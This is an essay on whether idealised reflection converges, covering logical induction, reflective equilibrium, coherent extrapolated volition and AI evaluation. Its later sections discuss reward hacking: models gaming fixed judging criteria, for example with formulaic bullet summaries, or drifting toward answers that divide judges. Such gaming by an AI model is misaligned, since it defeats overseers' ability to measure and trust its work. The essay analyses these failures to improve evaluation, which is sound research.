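### Credences that change through thinking

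A reasoner can also assign probabilities to claims it has not yet had time to prove or refute. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) compare this to a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's credence in the sentence on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Roughly, the reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

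Such a reasoner's credences have to converge. If the price of a share kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents, a trader could buy a share each time the price was low and sell it when the price was high. The trader would gain at least 20 cents per cycle without ever risking more than 40 cents, so the profits would have no limit. Doob's inequality restricts the same kind of crossing, but here the reasoner doesn't have to know all the consequences of its beliefs.

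*Logical Induction* (2016), a longer presentation of the theory, describes an algorithm that meets the criterion. Its prices approach $1 for sentences that can be proved and $0 for sentences that can be refuted. As with Putnam and Gold's procedures, there is no computable rule for when to stop. If a computer could calculate, for every sentence, a day after which the price would stay within 10 cents of its final value, it could also separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones. Logicians have proved that no computer can do that for all sentences.

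A logical inductor can change its mind by thinking, so it resembles a person reflecting on a hard problem more than an ideal Bayesian does. But people are probably easier to exploit. Augenblick and Rabin's forecasters tended to drift back towards 50% after moving away from it. If they had bought and sold shares at their stated credences, a trader could have sold to them when their credence was above 50% and bought from them when it was below, trading a larger fraction of a share the further the credence was from 50%. Closing each trade at the forecaster's next update would have earned an average of about 1.4 cents. The forecasters might have noticed their losses and corrected the habit. A person who reflects alone has no trader to reveal the pattern, and could keep making the same mistake however long they think.

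## Would ideal reflection have a single end point?

Some philosophers define truth or value as whatever people would accept if they investigated or reflected for long enough. Charles Sanders Peirce, for example, defined truth in 1878 as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". In one of his examples, one scientist calculates the speed of light from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons and another from a laboratory experiment. Their first results may differ, but they get closer together as each scientist improves their method.

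Peirce thought scientists come to agree because they are measuring the same thing, which stays the same whatever they think about it. Moral realists believe in moral facts of this kind, which careful people might gradually discover. Anti-realists don't, so if they expect people to agree after enough reflection, they need another reason, such as a shared human nature.

### Reflective equilibrium

The political philosopher John Rawls proposed a method of moral reflection in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes how a person starts with "considered" judgments, made in circumstances suited to moral thought, and looks for general principles that fit, explain and extend them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, the person revises one or the other. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles and the arguments for them. They reach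 reflective equilibrium when they have nothing left to revise.

Suppose someone believes that we should always save as many lives as possible, but also that a surgeon must not kill one patient to give organs to five others. They could drop the principle, add an exception to it, or accept the killing. Someone who values simple principles might choose differently from someone who trusts their intuitions, and both could end up with consistent beliefs. Rawls left open whether different people would reach the same reflective equilibrium.

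Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that a perfect reflective equilibrium can be unreasonable. They imagine someone whose considered judgments include the belief that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. This person could follow the method without mistakes and keep the belief. A defender of the method could allow only reasonable judgments as starting points, but then a good result would be due in large part to whatever made those judgments reasonable.

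Kelly and McGrath's objection also applies if everyone reaches the same equilibrium, because they might all have started with the same mistake. But it assumes that moral truths don't depend on us. Someone who thinks moral truth is whatever survives reflection would have to accept the random killer's conclusion as true for the killer, or explain what the killer's reflection lacked.

### What a better-informed person would want

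Other philosophers define value by the reactions of an idealised judge. In 1952 Roderick Firth described an "ideal observer" who knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. On his view, an act is right if such an observer would approve of it. Richard Brandt objected that two ideal observers might disagree.

Full-information theories apply a similar idea to what is good for one person. The simplest desire theory, that something is good for you if you want it, fails when you want a drug without knowing what it will do to you. Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton added a step in 1986 by asking what your fully informed self would want your actual self to want, as Shemmer explains in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011).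 An uneducated labourer's informed self might love proving theorems, but that doesn't make advanced mathematics good for the labourer.

In 1994, Michael Smith made the more ambitious claim that we have reason to do something only if all fully rational people would want it done in our circumstances. If their desires would not converge, there are no such reasons. Smith was hopeful that they would converge because he thought moral arguments tend to bring people to agreement. The experiments on moral judgment and group discussion give his hope mixed support at best, though their participants were not fully rational in his sense.

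Railton's theory allows much more disagreement than Smith's. It requires each person's informed self to reach an answer for that person, but the answers can differ between people. Two fully rational people who wanted incompatible things in the same situation would be a counterexample to Smith's theory. Followers of David Hume see no reason why this couldn't happen, because knowing every fact and reasoning perfectly doesn't seem to force anyone to want one thing for its own sake rather than another.

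### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed using humanity's idealised wishes as the goal of a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would act on these wishes only where they agreed. To explain the idea, Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B.

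Predicting what Fred would want is easy when he lacks one fact, but much harder when the change is years of education. Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong with the harder prediction.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The extrapolated wish is unpredictable or random | There is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | The wishes contradict one another | You won't want a banana if you get one, but will complain if you don't |
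| Distance | The wish is hard to explain to your present self | You find what your future self wants incomprehensible |

Spread includes path dependence, where what a person would come to want depends on how they grew up. Muddle can make a wish oscillate, because every attempt to satisfy it reverses it. Distance could be a problem even if everyone's wishes converged, because it might be that nobody alive would understand the result.

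In Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, consistent wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all of it. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

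This caution would prevent some disasters, but it doesn't resolve disagreements, and leaving a question open can also have permanent effects. If half of humanity's idealised selves want to settle other galaxies and half want to leave them untouched, an AI gives the second group what it wants for as long as it waits.

Arbital's later description, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, restricts the AI to what most existing people would predictably want after extrapolation. Nearly everyone might agree on little except that they don't want to be turned into paperclips. In the forum discussion *CEV*, one participant argues that people will agree less the more we extrapolate their wishes, and suggests finding what they agree on today before extrapolating it. This would give the AI more agreement to start from, but it could lock in a shared mistake that some people would have corrected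 by thinking separately.

### Can one person understand every life?

To compare all the lives a person could lead, a fully informed advisor would have to know what living each one is like. David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) argued that nobody could know this. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, illustrates the problem with ice cream. You can compare liquorice and peach by trying both, because your tastes stay the same. But someone choosing between being caring and attentive and living in "resolute obtuseness" is also choosing which sensibilities to have. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change so completely that they might have no personality of their own left to prefer either.

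Sobel considered two ways an advisor might live all the lives, which Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* calls the "serial" and "amnesia" agents. The serial agent lives one life after another and remembers them all. But someone who remembers being a film star can't find out what it is like to spend a whole life in a remote village without knowing anything else. The order of the lives would matter too, because the village might seem dull after a career in films and luxurious after ten years in prison.

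The amnesia agent forgets each life before starting the next, so it comes to each one fresh. But its judgments from different periods may conflict, and we need a rule for combining them. If the rule gives more weight to the judgment made in the village, village life may be ranked best. The agent was supposed to settle which life is best, but its answer now depends on a prior decision about which of its judgments to trust.

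Gwern replies that Sobel sets the standard too high by requiring an advisor who never makes a mistake. Every moral theory can face questions that are too hard to compute, such as whether to defuse a bomb that will explode only if a certain computer program eventually stops, so an objection that would defeat them all is probably too strong. This is a good defence of using an imperfect advisor in practice, but it is less helpful if the advisor's judgment is supposed to define what is good, because the advisor can be mistaken only if there is a standard separate from that judgment.

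The other obvious reply is to require the advisor to have less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to an advisor who knows everything about the options, not to one who knows as much as the person is capable of knowing. An advisor might also judge a life well without living it, as a doctor can judge that an illness is serious without having had it. But even a modest amount of information has to arrive in some order. David Velleman noted in 1988 that it also has to arrive in some form, and that a person might respond differently to the same facts presented in words than in pictures.

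### Two orders of learning

The following invented example shows how order could matter. Nadia has three beliefs that conflict in a way the philosopher Peter Singer made famous. She thinks she must ruin an expensive suit if that is the only way to save a child drowning in front of her. She thinks it is acceptable to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. And she thinks distance makes no moral difference. She is certain about the drowning child, so she has to give up one of the other two beliefs.

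Both beliefs start with a strength of 5. A visit to a distant village adds 2 to "distance doesn't matter", and an essay about our special duties to people near us adds 2 to "I may buy the suit". As soon as one belief is stronger, Nadia gives up the other. From then on, anything that supports the belief she gave up counts for half as much, because she reads it in light of her settled view.

| | "Distance doesn't matter" | "I may buy the suit" |
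|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 |
| Visit first | 7 | 5 |
| Then the essay | 7 | 6 |
| | | |
| Start | 5 | 5 |
| Essay first | 5 | 7 |
| Then the visit | 6 | 7 |

Nadia gives the money away in one version of her life and buys the suit in the other. Both versions have seen the same village and read the same essay. Their beliefs are consistent, and their views are stable if repeating the visit or rereading the essay teaches them nothing new. If Nadia had waited to decide until she had visited the village and read the essay, the beliefs would have been tied at 7.

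Order doesn't always matter in this example. If the visit had added more than 4 points, it would have persuaded Nadia even after the essay. The outcome depends on the order only when neither experience is more than twice as powerful as the other, so the two versions of Nadia would still agree on moral questions where the considerations on one side are much stronger.

A Bayesian would reach the same credence in either order, because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds and the order doesn't change the product. If there is a fact about whether distance matters morally, Nadia reasons badly by discounting the second experience, and one version of her ends up wrong. But if the right view for Nadia is just the one she would hold after reflection, she can't use an independent fact to decide which order was better. She would need a reason to prefer one way of reflecting, or to reject both.

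### Choosing how to reflect

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that we may have no neutral way to choose between ways of reflecting. People's values are a tangle of conflicting desires and habits, which reflection is supposed to turn into something definite. If a person already had a clear set of values, we could test a way of reflecting by giving them more information and checking that their values stayed the same. We can't use this test when reflection is supposed to produce the values we would be checking.

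For example, an altruist might learn that a certain novel turns most of its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. If ideal reflection includes reading it, she will end up an egoist and think it opened her eyes. Otherwise, she will remain an altruist and think she avoided being brainwashed.

Full information may not settle the matter either. Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why to anyone with a human brain. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, which his counterpart says would be a terrible mistake. The counterpart may have discovered something precious, or his values may no longer have anything to do with Carlsmith's. If there are no independent facts about value, the counterpart's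 extra knowledge can't by itself determine what Carlsmith should want.

A person could instead choose the way of reflecting they currently favour, but they may be torn between several, and their current favourite may be a poor choice. Asking which one they would favour after ideal reflection is circular, like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. It is also not enough that people endorse the process afterwards, since successful brainwashing could leave them grateful for it.

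Adding checks doesn't obviously help. Carlsmith considers having ten copies of himself think for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step for a thousand years. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of checkers. Any limit seems arbitrary, and without one the process never produces a verdict. This problem would disappear if the verdicts converged as the checks increased, but whether they would converge is the original question.

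David Enoch questioned in 2005 why anyone who thinks our attitudes create value should want to improve those attitudes first. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Enoch compares improving them to charging a watch's batteries. We charge the batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, so the watch can be wrong. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be right and a flat battery wouldn't matter.

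Part of Enoch's challenge is easy to answer. Someone who drinks petrol because they think it is gin has made a mistake by their own standards, and information would correct it. But this answer covers only mistakes about how to get what one already wants. Nadia knows what her money would do in either case, so the answer doesn't explain why one order of learning should have more authority over her than the other.

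### If only some of the answers agree

Even if ideal reflection has many end points, they may have a lot in common. Both versions of Nadia, for example, would save the drowning child. Carlsmith doubts that many of his idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible. If all the plausible selves reject torturing cats, torturing cats is a mistake for him, even if they disagree about patterns of light.

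A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests treating the remaining disagreement as a kind of vagueness. The word "bald" is useful even though some people are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Similarly, if some well-informed versions of a person recommend life A and others recommend life B, we can say that neither life is better for that person. On this approach, a claim is true if every acceptable way of reflecting leads to accepting it, false if every one leads to rejecting it, and indeterminate otherwise.

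How much this approach can settle depends on which ways of reflecting count as acceptable. Requiring all their end points to agree is very demanding. If there are 100 end points and each has an independent 1% chance of rejecting some sensible claim, the chance that all accept it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Requiring 95% to agree would be less strict, but then we need a way to count end points. If ten of them differ only in what Nadia ate for breakfast, it isn't clear whether to count them as ten or one.

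Another reply is that people can accept the result of a process because they endorse the process, as voters accept a fair election that their side lost. A fair process can have more than one acceptable result, so it wouldn't matter that reflection might have ended elsewhere. But voters don't usually think the winner of an election is the best candidate just because they won. And someone who learns that their favourite way of reflecting would make them stop loving their children could reasonably take that as a reason to distrust that way of reflecting.

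Shemmer examines a stricter test for an informed self's advice. If your informed self converts to a religion, which the evidence permits but doesn't require, and wants you to convert too, you have no good reason to follow. On the version of Railton's theory that Shemmer finds most coherent, the informed self may give only advice that you could reasonably accept, at least on the word of someone you have good reason to trust. By this standard, neither later version of Nadia could insist that the present Nadia adopt her view. Shemmer thinks the theory then fails for a different reason, because what is left falls short of what we ordinarily mean by a person's good.

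Carlsmith responds by treating idealised selves as advisors. He would listen to a version of himself who had seen the whole world and had unlimited patience, but would trust that self less as it became harder to understand. He decides how far to trust his idealised selves, even if they all agree. If they all turned out to resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, he could still refuse to follow them.

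One argument for betting on convergence is that if all ways of reflecting lead to the same answer, you gain by deferring to it, and if they don't, no answer is better than any other, so you lose nothing. One reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that this is true only for people who don't yet know what they value. Someone with firm convictions could lose something they care about by following a process that might as easily have ended somewhere else.

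### Guiding an AI by reflection

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried in 2012 to define idealised reflection mathematically. His approach is a form of indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a description of how to work out its goal rather than the goal itself. He starts with a mathematical model of a particular person, based on detailed data about their brain, and imagines this person in a simple world with an enormously powerful computer. They can think for as long as they like, simulate other people and ask them for advice. At the end they write down a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and the AI's goal is to maximise that function.

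Nobody has to run this process, because the AI only has to estimate the result, much as a mathematician can know something about a number too large to write out. Even a crude estimate could be useful, since the AI could predict that the person wouldn't choose a formula that rewards killing everyone.

Christiano's definition fixes who reflects, where they start and what tools they have, and lets that person decide when to stop. If the person finishes, the definition therefore gives a single answer, even if reflection in general has no single end point. But the answer might have been different if the brain data had come from someone else, or from the same person a year later. A designer who chose the starting point would then be choosing among the possible answers without knowing what they were. The designer could estimate the results for several starting points and check whether they agree.

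Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, tried in 2020 to do without a final authority. He compares the problem to learning a language. Dictionaries, teachers and ordinary speakers all provide evidence about correct usage, but any of them can be wrong. Demski wants an AI to learn norms in the same way, from feedback on its answers, feedback on how to interpret that feedback, and so on, without having to trust any level completely.

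Suppose an editor gives an AI's summary 40 points out of 100. She later says that she marks too harshly when she is tired, which suggests a score of 50. A colleague then points out that she blames tiredness too often, which suggests 45. The AI should use each comment to interpret the others and learn general lessons, such as how much it usually needs to adjust this editor's corrections.

The AI can always give its current best estimate, so it can act without waiting for an end point. Whether its estimates settle depends on how large the corrections are. If the first correction moves a score by 10 points and each later one is at most half the size of the one before, the later corrections can move the score by at most another 10 points in total. If every new level of feedback moves it by 10 points, the score may never settle. Demski's approach therefore doesn't need to assume that reflection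 converges, but it doesn't give a reason to expect reflection to converge either.

### Would a reflective society agree?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that a society with advanced AI and plenty of time to reflect would agree on what makes the future good. This agreement would have to be widespread and accurate, and people would have to act on it. It would also have to be very detailed if, as they argued in an earlier essay, only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value.

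People with different values already agree about a great deal, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is weak evidence that reflection would lead them to the same views. Health is useful for almost any purpose, so someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfying preferences both want to cure diseases. With much better technology, the first might want to create constantly blissful beings who hardly have preferences, and the second might think such lives nearly worthless. People may also agree because of pressure. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890, after the US government had pressed the church to end the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

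They also compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after 100 miles. People have done little moral reflection so far, and that may be the only reason they agree.

This comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers back together. Suppose two people's views each move at random by about one unit per step. After 10,000 steps, they will typically be about 140 units apart. If each step also brings them a tenth of the way back towards a common point, the typical distance never exceeds about 3.2 units. Moral facts or shared human needs might pull views together in this way. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore need a separate argument that the pull is absent or too weak, and they offer one for moral realists and another for anti-realists.

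If realism is true, they expect the correct moral view to seem strange or even alien to most people. People might believe it without wanting to act on it. If believing it would make them act, they might avoid learning about it, as some people avoid hearing how much they ought to give to charity. If anti-realism is true, they see little reason to expect people to reach exactly the same view. Two people who want to maximise pleasure would still have to agree on which experiences are the most pleasant and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how far to let reflection take them from their original values.

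The anti-realist half of the argument makes a convincing case that reflection would not lead to exact agreement. How much the remaining disagreement matters depends on how quickly value falls as the future departs from someone's ideal. Suppose one person thinks that 40% of resources should go towards wisdom and the rest towards pleasure, and another thinks that 60% should go towards wisdom. If people lose d² of the possible value when the share differs from their ideal by d, a 50% share gives each of them 99%. If any share more than one percentage point from their ideal is nearly worthless to them, the same compromise gives them almost nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that value is closer to the second case, so readers who reject their earlier essay have much less reason to worry about imperfect agreement.

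Powerful AI could help people find out how much the order of reflection matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect each person to be able to run billions of simulated reflections, with different starting points and methods, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. Someone like Nadia could then compare the conclusions these reflections reached. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would act on the results. For example, you might still buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspect that, after countless years of ethical thought, you would no longer see a reason to favour them over a stranger.

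They are more hopeful about trade between people who never agree. Suppose most people want a comfortable, familiar kind of utopia, and a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies we can reach, and each group might get nearly everything it wants. The same resources can sometimes serve both sides, for example in a society whose members are very happy and very wise. Trade would require only some people, perhaps a small minority, to reflect well and care about the result, as long as threats don't spoil the bargaining.

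Trade works less well when people care about what happens everywhere. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to remain recognisably human with people who hope for "worthy successors" radically different from us. The contributor thinks the two groups may be able to compromise. Dividing the galaxies would satisfy both if each cares mainly about having a large region of its own. But if the first group thinks a galaxy run by AI successors is a tragedy wherever it is, getting the Milky Way won't satisfy them.

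## When is it reasonable to stop evaluating?

People usually have to act before they know whether more thought would change their verdict. A developer who suspects that a proxy has failed, for example, has to decide whose verdict to judge it by. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that avoids this choice. Under this definition, a proxy that tracks the true reward while a system behaves in its usual way is hackable if the behaviour that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the usual behaviour. It is precise, but it only helps someone who can measure the true reward. Otherwise a stronger evaluator's verdicts have to stand in for the true reward, and what counts as failure depends on whether and how those verdicts change with more care.

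### What each pattern does to the definition

If verdicts converge, the final verdict can serve as the standard, and earlier verdicts are estimates of it. The proxy fails on an answer if it approves the answer but the final verdict is a rejection. This gives failure a definite meaning, even though the final verdict may be wrong and evaluators may not know when they have reached it.

If verdicts oscillate as reviews become more careful, there is no special reason to stop at any particular review. Suppose the proxy approves an answer, and three increasingly careful reviewers reject it, approve it and reject it. The proxy has failed after the first review, succeeded after the second and failed again after the third. The failure rate over many answers may still be steady, like the approval rate in the churning table. A developer could then know that, at each step, about 6% of approved answers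 fail, without being able to say which ones.

When verdicts drift or depend on the path, an answer can be said to fail only under a specified evaluation process. If a committee sides with whoever speaks last, an answer fails when its critic speaks last and passes when its defender does. The developer can run both orders and report how often each verdict comes up. Path dependence is harder to handle by averaging, because each process gives a settled verdict and someone has to decide how much weight to give each one.

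A phrase like "expert review" doesn't describe the process adequately. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a defensible report of reward hacking states the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs and the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit. It also states whether the model could inspect the tests and whether the behaviour continues once the loophole is closed.

### Four ways to repair the definition

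The simplest solution is to set a process and a budget in advance, such as three reviewers with an hour each, and accept the result. This prevents a developer from ordering reviews until one is favourable. But a model can be optimized for a fixed process. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy the criterion "well-organized" every time by opening each answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the answer contains.

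They tried leaving out a random part of the list of criteria at each training step. In the science experiment with their largest model, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak under ordinary training and 16.4 points when they dropped about half the criteria. Varying the criteria therefore slowed the decline but didn't stop it. A fixed evaluation process is probably safer as an occasional check than as a source of training rewards, as long as nobody picks the model that does best on the check.

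A second repair is to count only verdicts that every acceptable process agrees on. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly called a criterion wrongly credited only if all three judges on their panel rejected it. They describe the resulting error rates as lower bounds. If each judge notices a real mistake 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three notice it only 51% of the time. The more serious objection is that disputed cases never count as failures, so a model trained against the proxy could move towards answers that divide the judges while its measured failure rate stayed low.

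A developer can also report the range of results across evaluation processes. For Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, which reversed its preference when it stopped using the list of criteria, the share of prompts favouring the trained model would range from at most 22% to 86%. Such a range shows the disagreement but doesn't settle whether to release the model. Its width also depends on which processes are included, so adding a careless one can widen it. Reviewing more prompts won't make it narrower.

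The last repair is to treat the reversal rate as a measured uncertainty. If deeper review overturns 6% of approvals, a user can give any one approval a 94% chance of surviving that review. The strongest objection is that the rate may change as soon as a model learns from the approvals. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge since the previous check that the whole panel rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. An old reversal rate would therefore have been badly misleading for the weak judge but fairly reliable for the strong one.

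Combining the first and last repairs seems most useful for someone who has to judge many outputs. They can specify an evaluation process, measure how often it changes the verdict reached with less effort, and measure again whenever the outputs change.

### Courts and the last appeal

Courts can't leave a case open until everyone agrees, so the law puts an end to appeals. A losing party in an American federal court can usually appeal to a court of appeals and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Once the appeals are over, the judgment is final, and the parties can rely on it even if another court would have decided differently.

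A higher court may know more law, but the trial judge saw the witnesses and spent far longer on the case. Appeal courts therefore normally accept the trial court's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. This limits appeals to the questions that the higher court is likely to judge better.

Justice Robert Jackson discussed these limits in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brown v. Allen* (1953). The Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen* explains that the case combined the suits of four black prisoners sentenced to death in North Carolina, who argued that racism had tainted their jury selection. They used habeas corpus, a separate civil case in which a prisoner challenges the grounds for their detention. The Court allowed federal trial judges to use such cases to re-examine state convictions thoroughly, even after the ordinary appeals had ended.

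Jackson agreed with the outcome but thought that federal judges were using habeas corpus too freely. He wrote that when one court reviews another, it will reverse some decisions simply because judges see things differently, and this doesn't prove that the later decision is more just. He thought a "super-Supreme Court" would overturn many of the Supreme Court's reversals. He concluded that "we are infallible only because we are final".

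The remark distinguishes authority from accuracy. A final court decides what everyone has to do, and its verdict stops changing because nobody can appeal it. Someone who saw only the verdicts could mistake this for convergence.

Jackson also thought that unlimited review could make each review worse. A California court sentenced a man named Adamson to death in 1944, and he was still bringing appeals in 1949, after the Supreme Court had ruled against him and then twice refused to hear him again. Only 1.8% of habeas petitioners succeeded in 1952. Jackson feared that judges reading so many hopeless petitions would overlook the few good ones. If reviewers have a fixed amount of attention, adding another round of review for everyone means less care for each case.

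Limits on review can also be harsh. In one of the suits in *Brown*, the prisoners completed their state appeal one day after the 60-day limit. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this barred them from federal habeas review, although they faced execution. Congress restricted such review further in 1996. Simple Justice's *The Limits of Infallibility* (2016) reports one judge's opinion that this law expressed a political judgment that habeas review can't go on forever. That is a reason to end review at some point, but it isn't evidence that the last verdict is right.

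### Why published reversal rates differ so much

In its 2024 term, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed or vacated (cancelled) the lower court's decision in 44 of the 59 cases it reviewed and decided with full opinions, or 75%, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s *The Statistics* (2025). Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Statistics* reports a similar reversal rate, 75.8%, for the cases the Texas Supreme Court heard in its 2025–26 term. But the federal courts of appeals reversed only 7.9% of the appeals they decided on their merits in the year to September 2025, according to the federal judiciary's website, U.S. Courts.

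The main reason for the difference is probably selection. The courts of appeals have to decide most of the appeals that reach them, including weak ones. The Supreme Court considered 4,021 petitions in its 2024 term and agreed to hear 68, or 1.7%. Justices have little reason to spend time on a decision that everyone thinks is right, so the cases they choose are much more doubtful than average.

The higher figure can be very misleading, as it is for the Ninth Circuit, the federal court of appeals for the western states. SCOTUSblog's *Stat Pack for the 2024-25 Term* (2025) gives the court a 100% reversal rate because the Supreme Court reversed all four Ninth Circuit decisions it reviewed. But the Ninth Circuit decided 5,200 appeals on their merits in the year to September 2025, and four reversals are almost no evidence about the quality of the rest.

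The rest were not necessarily right either. The Supreme Court may refuse a case because it raises no major constitutional issue, even if most of the justices think the lower court got it wrong. The 7.9% figure also leaves out decisions that nobody appealed and counts partial reversals as affirmed. Deference to trial courts lowers it too, because appeal judges sometimes uphold a finding they would not have made themselves.

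The rate can also change even if the quality of the lower courts does not. Overley (2026) reports in *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* that the Supreme Court found fault with the courts of appeals less often in its 2025–26 term than in recent ones. The appeals courts may have made better decisions, or the justices may have picked different cases.

### An audit by random sample

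Random selection avoids this problem. Suppose an AI judge has approved 10,000 outputs, and an auditor draws 200 of them at random for deeper review. The reviewers reverse 12 approvals, or 6%. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the standard Wilson method, is about 3.5% to 10%, so the same review of all 10,000 outputs would probably reverse between 350 and 1,000 approvals.

The audit costs much less than reviewing everything. If a deeper review costs 20 times as much as the first one, as Yang and colleagues' stronger judge did, auditing 200 of 10,000 outputs adds 40% to the original cost, while reviewing all of them adds 2,000%. AI researchers already use small audits like this. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), people checked 100 randomly chosen labels from an AI judge for each type of question and source of data. Six errors in a sample of 100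 would give an interval of about 3% to 12% for the error rate.

The 6% measures disagreement with the second reviewers, who may also be wrong. The auditor can check their judgments with a third, deeper review of a subsample. The subsample has to include both outputs the second reviewers upheld and outputs they rejected, and the third reviewers shouldn't know which are which. Suppose the third reviewers check all 12 rejected outputs and a random quarter of the 188 upheld ones, with the following results.

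| Second verdict | Outputs | Checked again | Reversed by third review | Estimated reversals if all were checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 12 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Upheld | 188 | 47 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 200 | 59 | 5 | 11 |

The third reviewers restored three approvals and confirmed nine rejections. They also rejected two of the 47 upheld outputs they checked, which suggests they would reject about eight of all 188. By their standard, the first judge was wrong on about 17 of the 200 outputs, or 8.5%. If they had rechecked only the rejected outputs, as an appeal by the losing side would, they would have found nine errors (4.5%) and concluded that the first judge was more accurate than it had seemed.

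The third review would have changed about 11 of the 200 verdicts, a reversal rate of 5.5% compared with 6% at the previous step, so there is little sign that verdicts are settling. This conclusion is weak because two reversals among 47 outputs are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 14%. That uncertainty alone would put the first judge's error rate between about 6% and 18%. The auditor would learn most by checking more of the upheld outputs.

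Some of these reversals may be noise, which the auditor can measure by giving some outputs to a new group of second reviewers. The audit covers only approved outputs, so the auditor needs a separate sample of rejections to find good work that the first judge rejected.

### When another round costs more than it is worth

The usual rule in decision theory is to stop evaluating when the expected benefit of continuing no longer justifies the time and effort. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final decision minus a penalty for the thinking it requires. Under this definition, it is reasonable to stop and act when no further computation has a positive value.

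Suppose a firm is 90% sure that a program works. Releasing it would earn £100,000 if it works and lose £100,000 if it doesn't, so the firm expects to gain £80,000. A review costs £1,000 and gives the right verdict 80% of the time. If the reviewer rejects the program, the firm's confidence falls to 69%, which is still high enough to justify releasing it. A single review can't change the decision, so it seems worth nothing.

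Two reviews can change the firm's decision. If both reviewers reject the program and their mistakes are independent, the firm's confidence falls to 36% and it should cancel the release. Being able to cancel in that case is worth £2,800 on average. The firm needs the second review only if the first is negative, which happens 26% of the time, so the plan costs £1,260 on average. The firm should therefore order the first review, even though that review would be useless on its own.

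A rule that looks only one step ahead therefore tends to stop too early, as Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) explain in *Selecting Computations*. They prove that when the rule favours another computation, the best possible policy does too, but the best policy may also continue when the rule favours stopping. The firm can trust the rule when it favours another review, but before stopping it should check whether several more reviews together would be worth their cost.

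Hay and colleagues also prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. Knowing whether the program works would save the firm £100,000 in the 10% of cases where it doesn't, so perfect information is worth £10,000. At £1,000 per review, the best policy uses no more than ten reviews on average. A particular case may need more, because the verdicts can keep cancelling out. The best policy is certain to stop eventually, but there may be no number of steps that is always enough, as with other procedures that settle without a known bound.

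Whether it is reasonable to stop also depends on who chooses the next piece of evidence. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that the first small amount of information has some value to a decision-maker if it is the most useful information of that amount, but is almost always worthless if it is the least useful. An advocate could exploit this by repeatedly offering evidence too weak to change the decision, until the judge concludes that more evidence isn't worth hearing. A judge who asks for the evidence most likely to change their mind is harder to manipulate.

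With a limited budget, spreading reviews evenly may be wasteful. According to Frazier and Powell's *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, someone choosing the best of many identical-looking options often does better to ignore some and study the others more closely. A funder with 100 similar proposals and money for 100 reviews might learn more from five reviews each of 20 proposals. This helps with picking a winner, but an auditor who wants to know the error rate across all 100 still needs a random sample.

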